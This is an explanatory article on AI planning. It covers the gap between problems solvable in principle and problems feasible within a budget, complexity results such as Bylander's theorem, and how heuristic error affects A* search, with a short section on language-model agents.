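# Long-horizon planning by AI agents: what can be solved in principle and what can be solved within a budget

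## What it means for a plan to be possible and to be affordable

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a desired one. Programs plan delivery routes, factory schedules and robot movements, and more recently people have also used language models to plan. These are programs that write text and can operate other software. A planning problem is solvable in principle if a solution exists and some procedure would find it given unlimited time and memory. It is feasible if someone can find and carry out a solution within a stated budget of time, memory or money. Many problems are solvable in principle but far from feasible. The gap between the two grows fastest on long-horizon problems, whose plans have many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones.

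Suppose someone wants to make a cup of tea in an unfamiliar kitchen. The state is the whole situation at one moment. At the start, the kettle is empty and cold, the cup is in the cupboard, and the tea bags are in their box. An action is a step that changes the state, such as filling the kettle. The goal is a condition that a state can meet, here that the cup holds hot tea. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal, and its length is the number of actions in it. One plan of length six is to fill the kettle, switch it on, take down the cup, drop in a tea bag, wait for the water to boil, and pour. The order matters, since pouring before the water boils wouldn't produce hot tea.

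At each step the person could also do something useless, like opening the fridge, emptying the kettle again or putting the cup back. The number of actions available in a typical state is called the branching factor, and ten is a modest guess for the kitchen.

### Blind search

Blind search is a planning method that needs no knowledge of a domain beyond the possible actions, their effects and the goal. Starting from the present state, the planner works out the state that each possible action would produce. If none of those states meets the goal, it does the same from each of them in turn. It therefore tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on until it reaches a goal state. Generating the successors of one state is called a node expansion, and researchers measure search work by counting these expansions. The search is called blind because nothing tells the planner whether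 it is getting closer to the goal.

On a finite problem, blind search always finds a plan or establishes that none exists. If a plan passes through the same state twice, removing the steps between the two visits leaves a valid plan. So if any plan exists, there is one with fewer steps than the problem has states, and a search that tries plans in order of length will find one. If no plan exists, the search eventually runs out of new states and can stop.

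The trouble is the bill. With ten actions in every state there are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 10<sup>20</sup> of twenty steps. Suppose a machine checks a billion sequences a second:

| Steps in the plan | Sequences of that length | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 second |
| 12 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 11.6 days |
| 18 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 32 years |
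| 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3,200 years |
| 23 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.2 million years |

A faster computer helps very little. A machine a thousand times faster, given the same 3,200 years, gets through plans of 23 steps instead of 20. In general, with branching factor *b* there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences of *d* steps, and this exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A budget of *N* sequences reaches a depth of about log *N* / log *b*, so multiplying the budget by *b* adds only one step.

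The table overstates the work because it counts sequences, and many sequences end in the same state. Filling the kettle and then taking down the cup leaves the kitchen in the same state as doing the reverse. A planner can skip these repeats by keeping a list of the states it has already reached. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe the whole kitchen, there are only 2<sup>20</sup> states to visit, about a million. But a hundred such facts allow about 10<sup>30</sup> states, which is too many to visit or to store in memory. No known method is fast on every planning problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

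### How the distinction arose

Economists faced a similar problem before planning programs existed. Traditional theory assumed an "economic man" who could calculate which of his available actions would serve him best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon doubted that anyone in a real firm resembles this man. His alternative was satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a set standard without looking for the best one. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Planning researchers adopted the word for planning that accepts any plan that works, as distinct from optimal planning, which looks for a plan that minimizes some measure, such as the number of steps.

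Accepting any plan instead of insisting on the shortest does not shorten a blind search that tries plans in order of length, because the first plan it finds is already a shortest one. Accepting any plan, known as satisficing, reduces the search only when the planner has some reason to follow a promising line deep before it has tried everything shallower.

Simon also worked with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw to develop the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program first run in 1957 that tested how far general methods would go. GPS compared its current expression with the goal expression and picked out a difference between them. It then set a subgoal to reduce that difference, looked for a suitable operator, and set a further subgoal to apply it, so that a tree of goals grew under the original one. The core of the program contained nothing about any particular subject. A separate part supplied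 the facts for each kind of task. In the version described in Newell (1963), *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, the tasks were symbolic logic and the river-crossing puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals.

GPS soon ran into a memory budget. It outgrew the 4,096 words in its first computer, and its developers moved it to machines with 32,576. Newell calculated that about 16,000 of those words were left as working space and that each goal took up 100 to 150. The working space could therefore hold at most about 160 goals, even with no expressions stored.

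McCarthy and Hayes (1969) stated this distinction clearly in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, where they divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. (They used "heuristically adequate" more narrowly, and only tentatively, for a representation that can express the reasoning a solver goes through.) To isolate the epistemological part, they imagined a "Missouri program", named for its motto, "Show me". An experimenter gives the program a proof that some strategy will reach the goal, and the program checks the proof and acts on it. It never searches for a strategy. Checking a proposed twenty-step plan takes twenty steps, while blind search for the same plan takes the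 3,200 years.

McCarthy and Hayes also saw that the word "can" obscures the difference between what is possible in principle and what is possible within a budget. Under their basic definition, a person can bring about a result if some sequence of his outputs would produce it, regardless of what determines his actual outputs. If his outputs are taken to be the motions of his joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of those motions would carry him over. For computer programs, they listed three senses of "can". In the weakest, a subprogram that would achieve the goal exists and would fit in memory, though the program need not have any information about it. In the second, the information in memory also implies that this subprogram would work, by a proof the program is capable of checking. In the strongest, the program's standard problem-solving procedure will find the subprogram.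 The only limit in the list is room in memory. Even the strongest sense sets no time limit, so blind search on a finite problem satisfies it.

Their example of a safe shows how missing knowledge can make a task take longer. Anyone who dials the right combination opens the safe, so a successful strategy exists for everybody, but McCarthy and Hayes call it infeasible for a person who doesn't know the combination. That person could still try every combination. With five digits, as in their example, there are 100,000 possibilities, and trying them all at ten seconds each takes eleven and a half days. With ten digits, the same search takes over three thousand years.

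In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI independently. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) wrote that one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He reported that in automated theorem proving the explosion rapidly cancelled any advantage from more powerful computers, as in the table above. He also reported that general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems, and that the programs that did well had a great deal of human knowledge about their subject built in. British universities and the funding council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade afterwards.

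John McCarthy disputed this history in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He replied that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual meaning of the word, is a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. The two men hardly disagreed about the explosion itself, but they drew different conclusions from the need for heuristics. Lighthill took a heuristic to be stored human experience of a problem, and he thought it a serious setback for the field's grander hopes that nothing else worked. McCarthy saw how to represent such knowledge in a program as a central and unsolved research problem.

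Newell and Simon (1976) make limited resources part of the theory of problem solving. They hold that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, and generators of legal moves, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning ones. A solver therefore has to search, and it has to search selectively because its resources are small compared with the situations it faces. Newell and Simon also consider a machine that would not need to be selective, because it could search every branch of an exponentially growing tree in parallel, taking the same time for each further level. For such a machine, "solvable in principle" and "feasible" would mean nearly the same thing. They set it aside because no real computer or person works that way.

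### Language models and agents

A language model brings a great deal of human knowledge to a problem without a programmer having to enter it piece by piece. It is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model to compute these probabilities using enormous quantities of writing, including recipes, repair manuals, computer programs and instructions for making tea.

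A language model asked for a plan can write the steps directly, or it can first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in which it tries a step, finds a problem and goes back. Longer reasoning takes more test-time compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task), which researchers usually count in tokens. The problem statement and the reasoning so far must fit in the context window, which limits how much text the model can take into account at once.

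A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop with other software. The model writes a request, such as to query a database or run a program. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. In planning terms, the model acts as a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A policy doesn't need to search through possible sequences of actions to choose the next one.

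An agent built on a language model has budgets for tokens, actions and money as well as time and memory. The context window is often the memory that fills up first. Tokens measure the text the model reads and writes. Actions need a separate budget because they have real effects. A classical planner can simulate an action a million times without changing anything, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Money often limits the other budgets, since providers charge for tokens and many tools charge per use. One budget can sometimes be traded for another. For example, a search that discards its list of visited states saves memory but takes longer because it repeats work.

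A run ends in exhaustion when it stops because one of its budgeted resources has run out. A larger budget may rescue such a run. An agent that declares the task finished with a wrong answer and budget to spare has failed in a different way, and a larger budget does nothing for it.

If a model's policy picks the right action in nearly every state, little search is needed. A twenty-step plan takes about twenty decisions, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. If the policy can only narrow ten possible actions down to three at each step, and the model has to search among those, the 10<sup>20</sup> sequences shrink to about 3.5 billion, which the machine in the table could check in three and a half seconds. The growth is still exponential, however, and the computation that used to cover 20 steps now covers about 42. An agent that follows a single line without searching,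 and goes wrong at 5 per cent of its steps, independently each time and with no chance of repair, would complete a twenty-step plan 36 per cent of the time. It would complete a hundred-step plan about 0.6 per cent of the time, or once in some 170 attempts on average. Real agents can notice mistakes and sometimes undo them, so these calculations don't settle whether tool-using agents escape the exponential growth, postpone it, or meet it in another form.

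## Why planning is hard in the worst case, and what that leaves open

Blind search is exponentially slow, but a better method might not be. Complexity theorists study how much time and memory a problem demands of any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. They measure cost against the size of the problem's description. A cost is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube, and theorists usually count polynomial time as fast. They also prefer questions with a yes-or-no answer, and for planning they use two:

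- Plan existence: does the problem have any plan at all?
- Bounded plan existence: does it have a plan of at most *k* actions, where *k* is part of the question?

A fast method that finds a plan, or reports that there is none, would also decide plan existence. A fast method for finding shortest plans would also decide bounded plan existence. So each planning task is at least as hard as the matching existence question.

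### Bylander's theorem

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) answered both questions for STRIPS, a planning language. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute introduced STRIPS in 1971 and used it for a robot called Shakey. A STRIPS problem has a finite list of conditions, each of which is true or false in any state. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take effect, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Bylander's example is Blocksworld, a toy domain where a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Before the planner can move block C from block A to the table, C must be on A and nothing may be on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

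A problem's description can be tiny compared with its number of states. Bylander's encoding of *b* blocks has *b*<sup>2</sup> + *b* conditions and *b*<sup>3</sup> − *b*<sup>2</sup> actions, so ten blocks need 110 conditions and 900 actions, but they can be arranged in about 59 million ways.

Bylander proved that both questions are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, because a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it.

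With *n* conditions there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and a shortest plan may pass through a large share of them, which is too many steps to store in the memory PSPACE allows. To show that planning still belongs to PSPACE, Bylander uses a method due to Walter Savitch that never stores the plan. To find out whether a state T can be reached from a state S within *N* steps, the method tries every state M as a midpoint. It checks whether M can be reached from S in half the steps and then, reusing the same memory, whether T can be reached from M in the other half. It keeps halving in the same way until only single steps remain, which it checks against the list of actions.

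Halving a plan of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps *n* times reduces it to single steps, so a problem with 100 conditions needs about a hundred levels of midpoints. If each level stores three 100-bit states, they all fit in four kilobytes. However, each midpoint has 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, so the search can take more than 10<sup>3,000</sup> checks in the worst case. The method is too slow for practical planning, but it shows that memory is not the obstacle.

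Bylander expresses computation as a planning problem to show that nothing in PSPACE is harder than planning. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. STRIPS conditions describe the symbol in each square, the machine's position on the tape and its internal state. Each rule becomes three actions for each square. One combines the machine's position, its internal state and the current symbol into a single condition, one rewrites the symbol, and one moves the machine. The goal is for the machine to stop with the answer yes. A plan is a record of the machine's run, and it exists exactly when the answer is yes.

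The translation is quick, because the number of actions grows only with the number of rules times the number of squares. So a fast method for every STRIPS problem could be used to quickly answer every question that a program can answer in polynomial memory. This is why most researchers don't expect to find such a method, though nobody has proved that it is impossible.

The actions in this construction are simple, with at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Bylander tried many other restrictions, but few made planning easy. Deciding whether a plan exists stays PSPACE-complete if every action changes only one condition. It becomes NP-complete if actions can make conditions true but never false. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers come with evidence that a fast program can check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No fast method is known for them either. Here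 the evidence is the plan, and a shortest plan has no more actions than there are conditions, because each action in it makes at least one more condition true. Planning becomes polynomial if every action changes only one condition and no action requires a condition to be false.

More than thirty years later, one of the simplest cases is still open. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies problems whose actions have one precondition and one effect. Deciding whether a plan exists for these problems is at least as hard as anything in NP, but nobody knows whether it belongs to NP or is as hard as planning in general. The answer depends largely on whether shortest plans in this class can be exponentially long. For five conditions, which give 32 states, a computer-assisted proof showed that no shortest plan has more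 than 29 actions. For six conditions and 64 states, the maximum is 39 actions, and confirming it took about two weeks on one processor core. Jonsson and co-workers proved in 2014 that allowing a second precondition makes planning PSPACE-complete again, contrary to what Bylander had guessed.

### Plan length and the work of finding a plan

A planning problem can take a lot of computation because its plans are long or because they are hard to find. PSPACE-completeness does not distinguish between these two causes, though some familiar puzzles have only one of them.

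Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 disks must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again, onto the largest disk. The shortest plan for *n* disks therefore takes twice as many moves as the one for *n* − 1, plus one, for a total of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. With 64 disks, a machine making a billion moves a second would need about 585 years.

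Yet solving the Tower of Hanoi requires no search. On every other move, starting with the first, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On the remaining moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. This makes the puzzle a convenient test for language models, because writing out all the moves is hard even though the rule is easy.

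In *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems*, Liberatore distinguishes the length of a plan from the length of its shortest description. He gives a program of a few lines that prints the numbers from 0 to 128. Changing one number in it would make the output vastly longer but leave the program nearly the same size. The rule for solving Tower of Hanoi is also a short description of a long plan. Not every long plan has a short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences. A short description doesn't make a plan quicker to carry out, but sometimes the plan doesn't need to be carried out. For example, engineers can treat checking whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state as a planning problem, and even an exponentially long plan is useful to them as proof of a fault.

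In Blocksworld, plans are short but choosing among them is hard, nearly the reverse of Tower of Hanoi. A planner can put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice. If it leaves alone any block that is already in its final position and has only correctly placed blocks beneath it, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because every other block must move at least once. To do better, the planner must choose which blocks to set aside so that the others can go straight to their final places. Bylander cites proofs by Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau and by Stephen Chenoweth that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

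Sokoban combines both difficulties. The player must push boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

| Puzzle | Length of a shortest plan | Finding some plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves | A simple rule gives each move | The same rule |
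| Blocksworld, *n* blocks | At most 2*n* moves | Fast | NP-hard |
| Sokoban | Exponential in some levels | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, general-purpose planners compete on a common set of problems. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) examined the ten domains of the third and fourth competitions. In five of them, as in Blocksworld, a planner can find some plan in polynomial time by handling one subgoal after another, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. These five domains involve transporting goods and people or collecting data with satellites and planetary rovers. In a delivery problem, for example, a planner can find a plan by delivering the packages one at a time. Finding a shortest plan is harder because the planner has to work out which errands to combine.

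In other competition domains, even deciding whether a plan exists is hard. For the card game FreeCell, both questions are NP-complete. Plan existence is also NP-hard in Pipesworld, where batches of oil products move through pipelines that must always stay full, and certain products may never touch.

The Airport domain is harder still. Aircraft move along taxiways, only one can occupy a segment at a time, and safety rules keep some neighbouring segments empty. Some of the competition problems use real data from Munich Airport. Helmert proved that both questions are PSPACE-complete for this domain by translating a puzzle about sliding tokens into taxiways and aircraft. Some of these problems have shortest plans of exponential length, so any planner needs exponential time to write one down. Helmert also reports, without including the proof, that Airport planning remains PSPACE-complete even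 if at most one action is possible in each state. The planner then has no choices to make, and the difficulty comes entirely from how long the only possible sequence of actions may run before it reaches the goal, stops or starts to repeat.

If the number of actions allowed is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, bounded plan existence is in NP, because a program can check a proposed plan quickly. Most plans that anyone intends to carry out are within this limit. The difficulty is then in finding a plan, and no known method does this quickly in the worst case.

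### Chance and hidden information

These results assume that the planner knows the starting state and that actions always have their expected effects. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, drop the second assumption and use building a sand castle as their example. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. If there is only time for two actions, digging and then building succeeds with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼, or 3/8. Trying to build twice succeeds with probability ¼ + ¾ × ¼, or 7/16, so it is better not to dig the moat.

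Even this comparison requires adding up every way things could turn out, and the number of ways can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Checking a plan, which was easy in McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program, becomes hard too. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions is likely enough to succeed is complete for PP, a class that contains all of NP. To decide whether a good enough short sequence exists, a planner would have to find a candidate and also do this hard check.

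A plan that responds to what happens along the way can do better than a fixed sequence of actions. In earlier work, Littman and his co-authors asked whether any such plan reaches the goal with the required probability. The question is PSPACE-complete if plans must end after a polynomial number of actions. Without that limit it is EXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Theorists have a proof, not just an expectation, that no polynomial-time method exists for EXP-complete problems. The plan itself may also take exponential space to write down, because it must include a response to every possible turn of events.

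Hidden information makes planning harder in another way. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) describes a robot in front of a door that may or may not be open. If the robot can't look, it needs a "secure plan", which reaches the goal from every possible starting state, whatever happens on the way. In the paper's planning language, deciding whether an ordinary plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in STRIPS, while deciding whether a secure plan exists is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is like NP except that the evidence may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check, and its hardest problems also provably have no polynomial method. If the number of steps is fixed, finding an ordinary plan is NP-complete, but secure planning is still harder than that, as far as anyone knows.

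Tool-using agents usually have to deal with both uncertain outcomes and incomplete information. A call to a service can fail for no visible reason, and the agent sees only the part of a database or file system that it has asked for. But it can look again after each action, so it rarely needs a plan that works without any observations.

### What a hardness proof covers

Bylander's theorem is about planning problems themselves, so it applies to any method of solving them. In the early 1990s, some researchers were building reactive planners, which choose one action at a time, and anytime planners, which can stop early and return their best answer so far. They were motivated partly by the computational complexity of planning. Bylander called this motivation "somewhat misguided" because changing the algorithm doesn't make the same goals easier to guarantee. This is also true when the planner is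 a person working by hand or a language model with tools. Both, like an ordinary search program, may do well if they settle for less than a guarantee on every problem.

The theorem also concerns how the computation required grows across an infinite class of problems, so it cannot show that any single problem is hard. For any particular Sokoban level, there is a very short program that instantly prints the solution or reports that there is none. Finding that program may take a lot of work or very little, and the theorem does not settle which. A proof that planning is PSPACE-complete therefore gives no estimate of how long it would take to reorganise one company's files.

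Worst cases may also be rare. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, warn that worst-case results might not be a good guide to the average case, or to the problems that usually come up in a given domain. Bylander showed in 1993 that under certain assumptions about how problems arise, most of them can be solved efficiently. Conversely, a problem that can be solved in polynomial time may still take more computation than is available. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, which has 45 million ways to load a container onto a truck at some location.

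Planning programs solve large practical problems, and Bylander ends his paper by asking why. His analysis covers only general properties that problems in any domain can have, such as the number of preconditions per action. He concludes that probably no set of such properties makes planning efficient wherever it applies. If so, practical domains must be manageable for reasons specific to them. On his pessimistic reading, each domain needs its own analysis and planning algorithm. More optimistically, he thinks whole classes of domains might be easy for similar reasons.

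Brafman and Domshlak (2003) describe such a class in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*. They study problems in which each action changes a single condition, as is often the case in spacecraft hardware, where a command usually affects one component. They draw an arrow from condition *p* to condition *q* whenever an action that changes *q* depends on the value of *p*. A valve, for instance, depends on the unit that drives it. If the arrows form a tree-like network and only a limited number point to any one condition, their algorithm finds a plan in polynomial time. This guarantee does not extend to more tangled networks, even those without cycles. They give an example of one such network in which every action is reversible but the shortest plan is still exponentially long.

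Results from the planning competitions give some support to Bylander's optimistic reading. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) writes that general planners could solve vastly larger benchmark problems in 2004 than in 1998, mainly because of heuristics based on a simplified problem in which no action ever makes a condition false. But Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, point to evidence that much of this success came from structural similarities among the benchmarks. Five of the seven domains in the first competition were variants of transportation. A planner's results on those domains are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a problem with a different structure.

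## How heuristics order the search, and why nearly perfect ones can fail on long plans

A heuristic estimates the distance from a state to the goal. A planner can use it to expand states in a better order than blind search does, and may reach the goal after examining only a small fraction of the states. How much this helps on a long plan depends on the heuristic's errors, and even more on whether the planner must prove that its plan is the shortest.

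### Best-first search on a small example

Suppose someone in the hall of a building wants to reach the exit through as few doors as possible. One route goes through rooms A, B and C and has four doors. The other goes through rooms D and E and has three. Rooms A and B also have doors straight to the exit, but these are locked. As a heuristic, the planner counts the doors on the shortest route to the exit as if no door were locked. The count is 1 for rooms A, B, C and E, and 2 for room D. It is never too high, because unlocking doors cannot make the shortest route longer. Researchers call a heuristic with this property admissible.

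Best-first search keeps two lists of states (Hansen and Zhou, 2011, *Anytime Heuristic Search*). The open list holds the states the planner has generated but not yet expanded, and the closed list holds those it has expanded. In each round the planner takes the most promising state from the open list, moves it to the closed list and adds its successors to the open list. It stops when the state it takes is a goal.

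The best-known version is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It ranks states by *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start to the state and *h* is the estimated number of steps from there to the goal. So *f* estimates the length of a whole plan that passes through the state, and A* always takes the state with the smallest *f*. If two states tie, the planner in this example takes the one with the smaller *h*.

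| Round | State expanded | Open list afterwards, with *f* = *g* + *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | A: 1 + 1 = 2; D: 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | A | B: 2 + 1 = 3; D: 3 |
| 3 | B | D: 3; C: 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 4 | D | E: 2 + 1 = 3; C: 4 |
| 5 | E | Exit: 3 + 0 = 3; C: 4 |

In the sixth round the planner takes the exit from the open list and has its three-door plan. Room C is still on the list, but any plan through it needs at least four doors, so the planner can ignore it. With an admissible heuristic, A* can always stop this way with a shortest plan. If *h* is zero everywhere, A* becomes blind search in order of length.

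Greedy search ranks states by *h* alone. In the building it expands the hall, A, B and C and then takes the exit. It needs one expansion fewer than A*, but its plan is one door longer. Weighted A* lies between the two methods and ranks states by *g* + *w* × *h*, where the weight *w* is greater than 1. With a weight of 3 it behaves like greedy search in this building. Weighted A* usually finds a plan much sooner than A* does. That plan can be longer than the shortest one, but it is at most *w* times as long if the heuristic is admissible.

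The procedure works with any score *h* that ranks states, even if it isn't a distance. For example, *h* can be based on probabilities that a language model has learned.

### How error turns into work

With a perfect heuristic, the planner expands only the states on a shortest path. Pohl (1969) proved this in *Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search*, then asked how much extra search an imperfect heuristic causes. He studied an idealised search tree with a single goal, where every state has the same number of successors.

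Suppose the shortest plan has *d* steps and every state offers *b* wrong options. The planner can reverse any step, but wrong branches never otherwise rejoin the right path. Suppose it leaves the right path after *i* steps and then takes *j* wrong ones. After these *i* + *j* steps, it must go back *j* steps and then complete the remaining *d* − *i* to reach the goal. The whole plan would have *d* + 2*j* steps, because each wrong step must also be undone.

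Before A* can return a plan of *d* steps, it must expand every state it reaches whose *f* is below *d*. If the heuristic is too low by a constant *c*, a state *j* steps down a wrong branch has *f* = *d* + 2*j* − *c*. This is below *d* only when *j* is less than *c*/2, so A* follows wrong branches to the same depth however long the plan is. With ten wrong options at each step and an error of 6, it goes two steps deep and expands 110 extra states for each state on the right path, so doubling the plan's length about doubles the work.

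A heuristic that is too low by a fraction *e* of the true distance leads to a different result. Now *f* = *i* + *j* + (1 − *e*)(*d* − *i* + *j*), which is below *d* while *j* is less than *e*(*d* − *i*)/(2 − *e*). Near the start, where *i* is zero, the planner follows wrong branches to a depth of about *ed*/(2 − *e*). This depth grows in proportion to the length of the plan, so the number of states grows exponentially. With ten wrong options and estimates that are 10 per cent too low, the depth is *d*/19:

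| Steps in the plan | Depth of wrong branches at the start | States in them, roughly | Time at a billion states a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 200 | 10 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 11 seconds |
| 400 | 21 | 10<sup>21</sup> | More than 30,000 years |

This heuristic is still very useful. With a budget that lets blind search reach a depth of 10, A* can find plans of about 200 steps, because the heuristic divides the exponent by 19. But the work still grows exponentially with plan length. Knowing the halfway state of a 200-step plan would reduce the work at the start from 10<sup>10</sup> states to about 10<sup>5</sup> for each half, which is why splitting a problem into subgoals is attractive.

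Pohl's own analysis allowed estimates to be too high or too low and assumed that the errors misled the planner as badly as possible. On a tree with two successors per state, a goal *k* steps away and errors of at most *E*, A* visits up to 2<sup>*E*</sup>*k* + 1 states, while greedy search visits up to 2<sup>2*E*−1</sup>*k* + 1. For a goal 100 steps away and errors of at most 5, A* visits up to 3,201 states and greedy search up to 51,201. A* does better because it includes *g*, which rises with every wrong step even where the estimate is misleading. Gaschnig (1977), in *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?*, later gave a simple formula for the worst-case number of states visited on such trees in terms of the relative error.

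Whether the linear or the exponential case applies in practice depends on how the error of real heuristics changes as plans get longer. Helmert and Mattmüller worked this out for several competition domains in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (2008). The simplest is GRIPPER, where a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. For an even number *n* of balls, the shortest plan has 3*n* − 1 steps. The robot picks up and drops each ball once, makes *n*/2 trips with two balls each, and returns *n*/2 − 1 times.

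Their main heuristic is the length of a shortest plan for a simplified problem in which no action makes a condition false. In this version of GRIPPER, the robot is in both rooms at once after its first move, so it needs no more trips and finishes in 2*n* + 1 steps. For many balls, this estimate is about two thirds of the true distance. In the worst cases, the estimate is about three quarters of the true distance in LOGISTICS, a parcel-delivery domain, and one quarter in Blocksworld. The error therefore grows in proportion to the plan's length, which is the case in which search grows exponentially. With an error of one third, the planner follows wrong branches of the tree to a depth of one fifth of the plan's length.

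Other heuristics do worse. A pattern database stores exact distances for a version of the problem that keeps only some of its features. If the database's size must stay polynomial in the size of the problem, it has room for so few features that its estimate can approach zero as a share of the true distance as problems grow. Adding the estimates from several databases that cover separate parts of the problem usually keeps the total proportional to the true distance.

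### An error of a single step

A heuristic with a constant error would therefore be much better than those planners have now, and the tree calculation suggests that long plans would then take little computation to find. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (workshop paper 2007, AAAI 2008), Helmert and Röger examined whether this is true of planning problems. They assumed a heuristic whose estimate is exactly *c* steps too low everywhere, except that it never drops below zero, and counted the states that A* must expand.

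Nobody expects to have such a heuristic in most domains. In the competition domains where finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, a fast way to compute the heuristic would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Helmert and Röger assumed that a planner had one anyway, to find out how much it could gain from better heuristics alone.

In 1977 Pohl proved that A* needs only linear work if the heuristic's error is constant, and Gaschnig extended this to errors that grow with the logarithm of the distance, for which the work is polynomial. Both results assume that there is only one goal state, that only one path leads to each state, and that the branching factor stays the same as problems get larger. Planning problems rarely meet these assumptions. Larger problems usually offer more actions in each state, and different orders of the same actions often lead to the same state. Helmert and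 Röger dropped all three assumptions, and the assumption of a single path to each state turned out to matter most.

Their theorem for GRIPPER gives exact numbers. With *n* balls there are 2 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 2*n* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *n*(*n* − 1) × 2<sup>*n*−2</sup>) reachable states. The factor of 2 is for the robot's two positions, and the terms in brackets count the cases in which it holds no balls, one ball or two. If *n* is even and the heuristic is wrong by 1 or 2, A* must expand three fewer than half of these states. If it is wrong by 3 or more, A* must expand all but 2*n* + 2 of them, so the heuristic is practically worthless. If *n* is odd, A* must expand all but three states even when the error is only 1.

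Helmert and Röger also measured the counts on the competition's own GRIPPER problems, and the results match the theorem:

| Balls | Steps in a shortest plan | States A* must expand, error of 1 | States A* must expand, error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 246 |
| 6 | 17 | 925 | 1,842 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 10 | 29 | 34,301 | 68,586 |
| 12 | 35 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 14 | 41 | 991,229 | 1,982,434 |
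| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

With a perfect heuristic and a sensible rule for ties, A* would expand 47 states in the last problem. An error of one step in the heuristic raises that to more than five million.

The cause is the large number of equally good ways to order the same work. The robot can carry any two balls first, then any two of the rest. After four trips with 16 balls, any eight of them may be in the second room. That alone makes 12,870 states, each on some shortest plan. For each state, the steps taken so far plus the true remaining distance come to 47, so an estimate that is one too low gives an *f* of 46. A* must expand every state with an *f* of 46 before it can return a 47-step plan. But in the tree, leaving the one right path always added two steps, so an estimate one step too low still ranked a wrong turn behind the right path.

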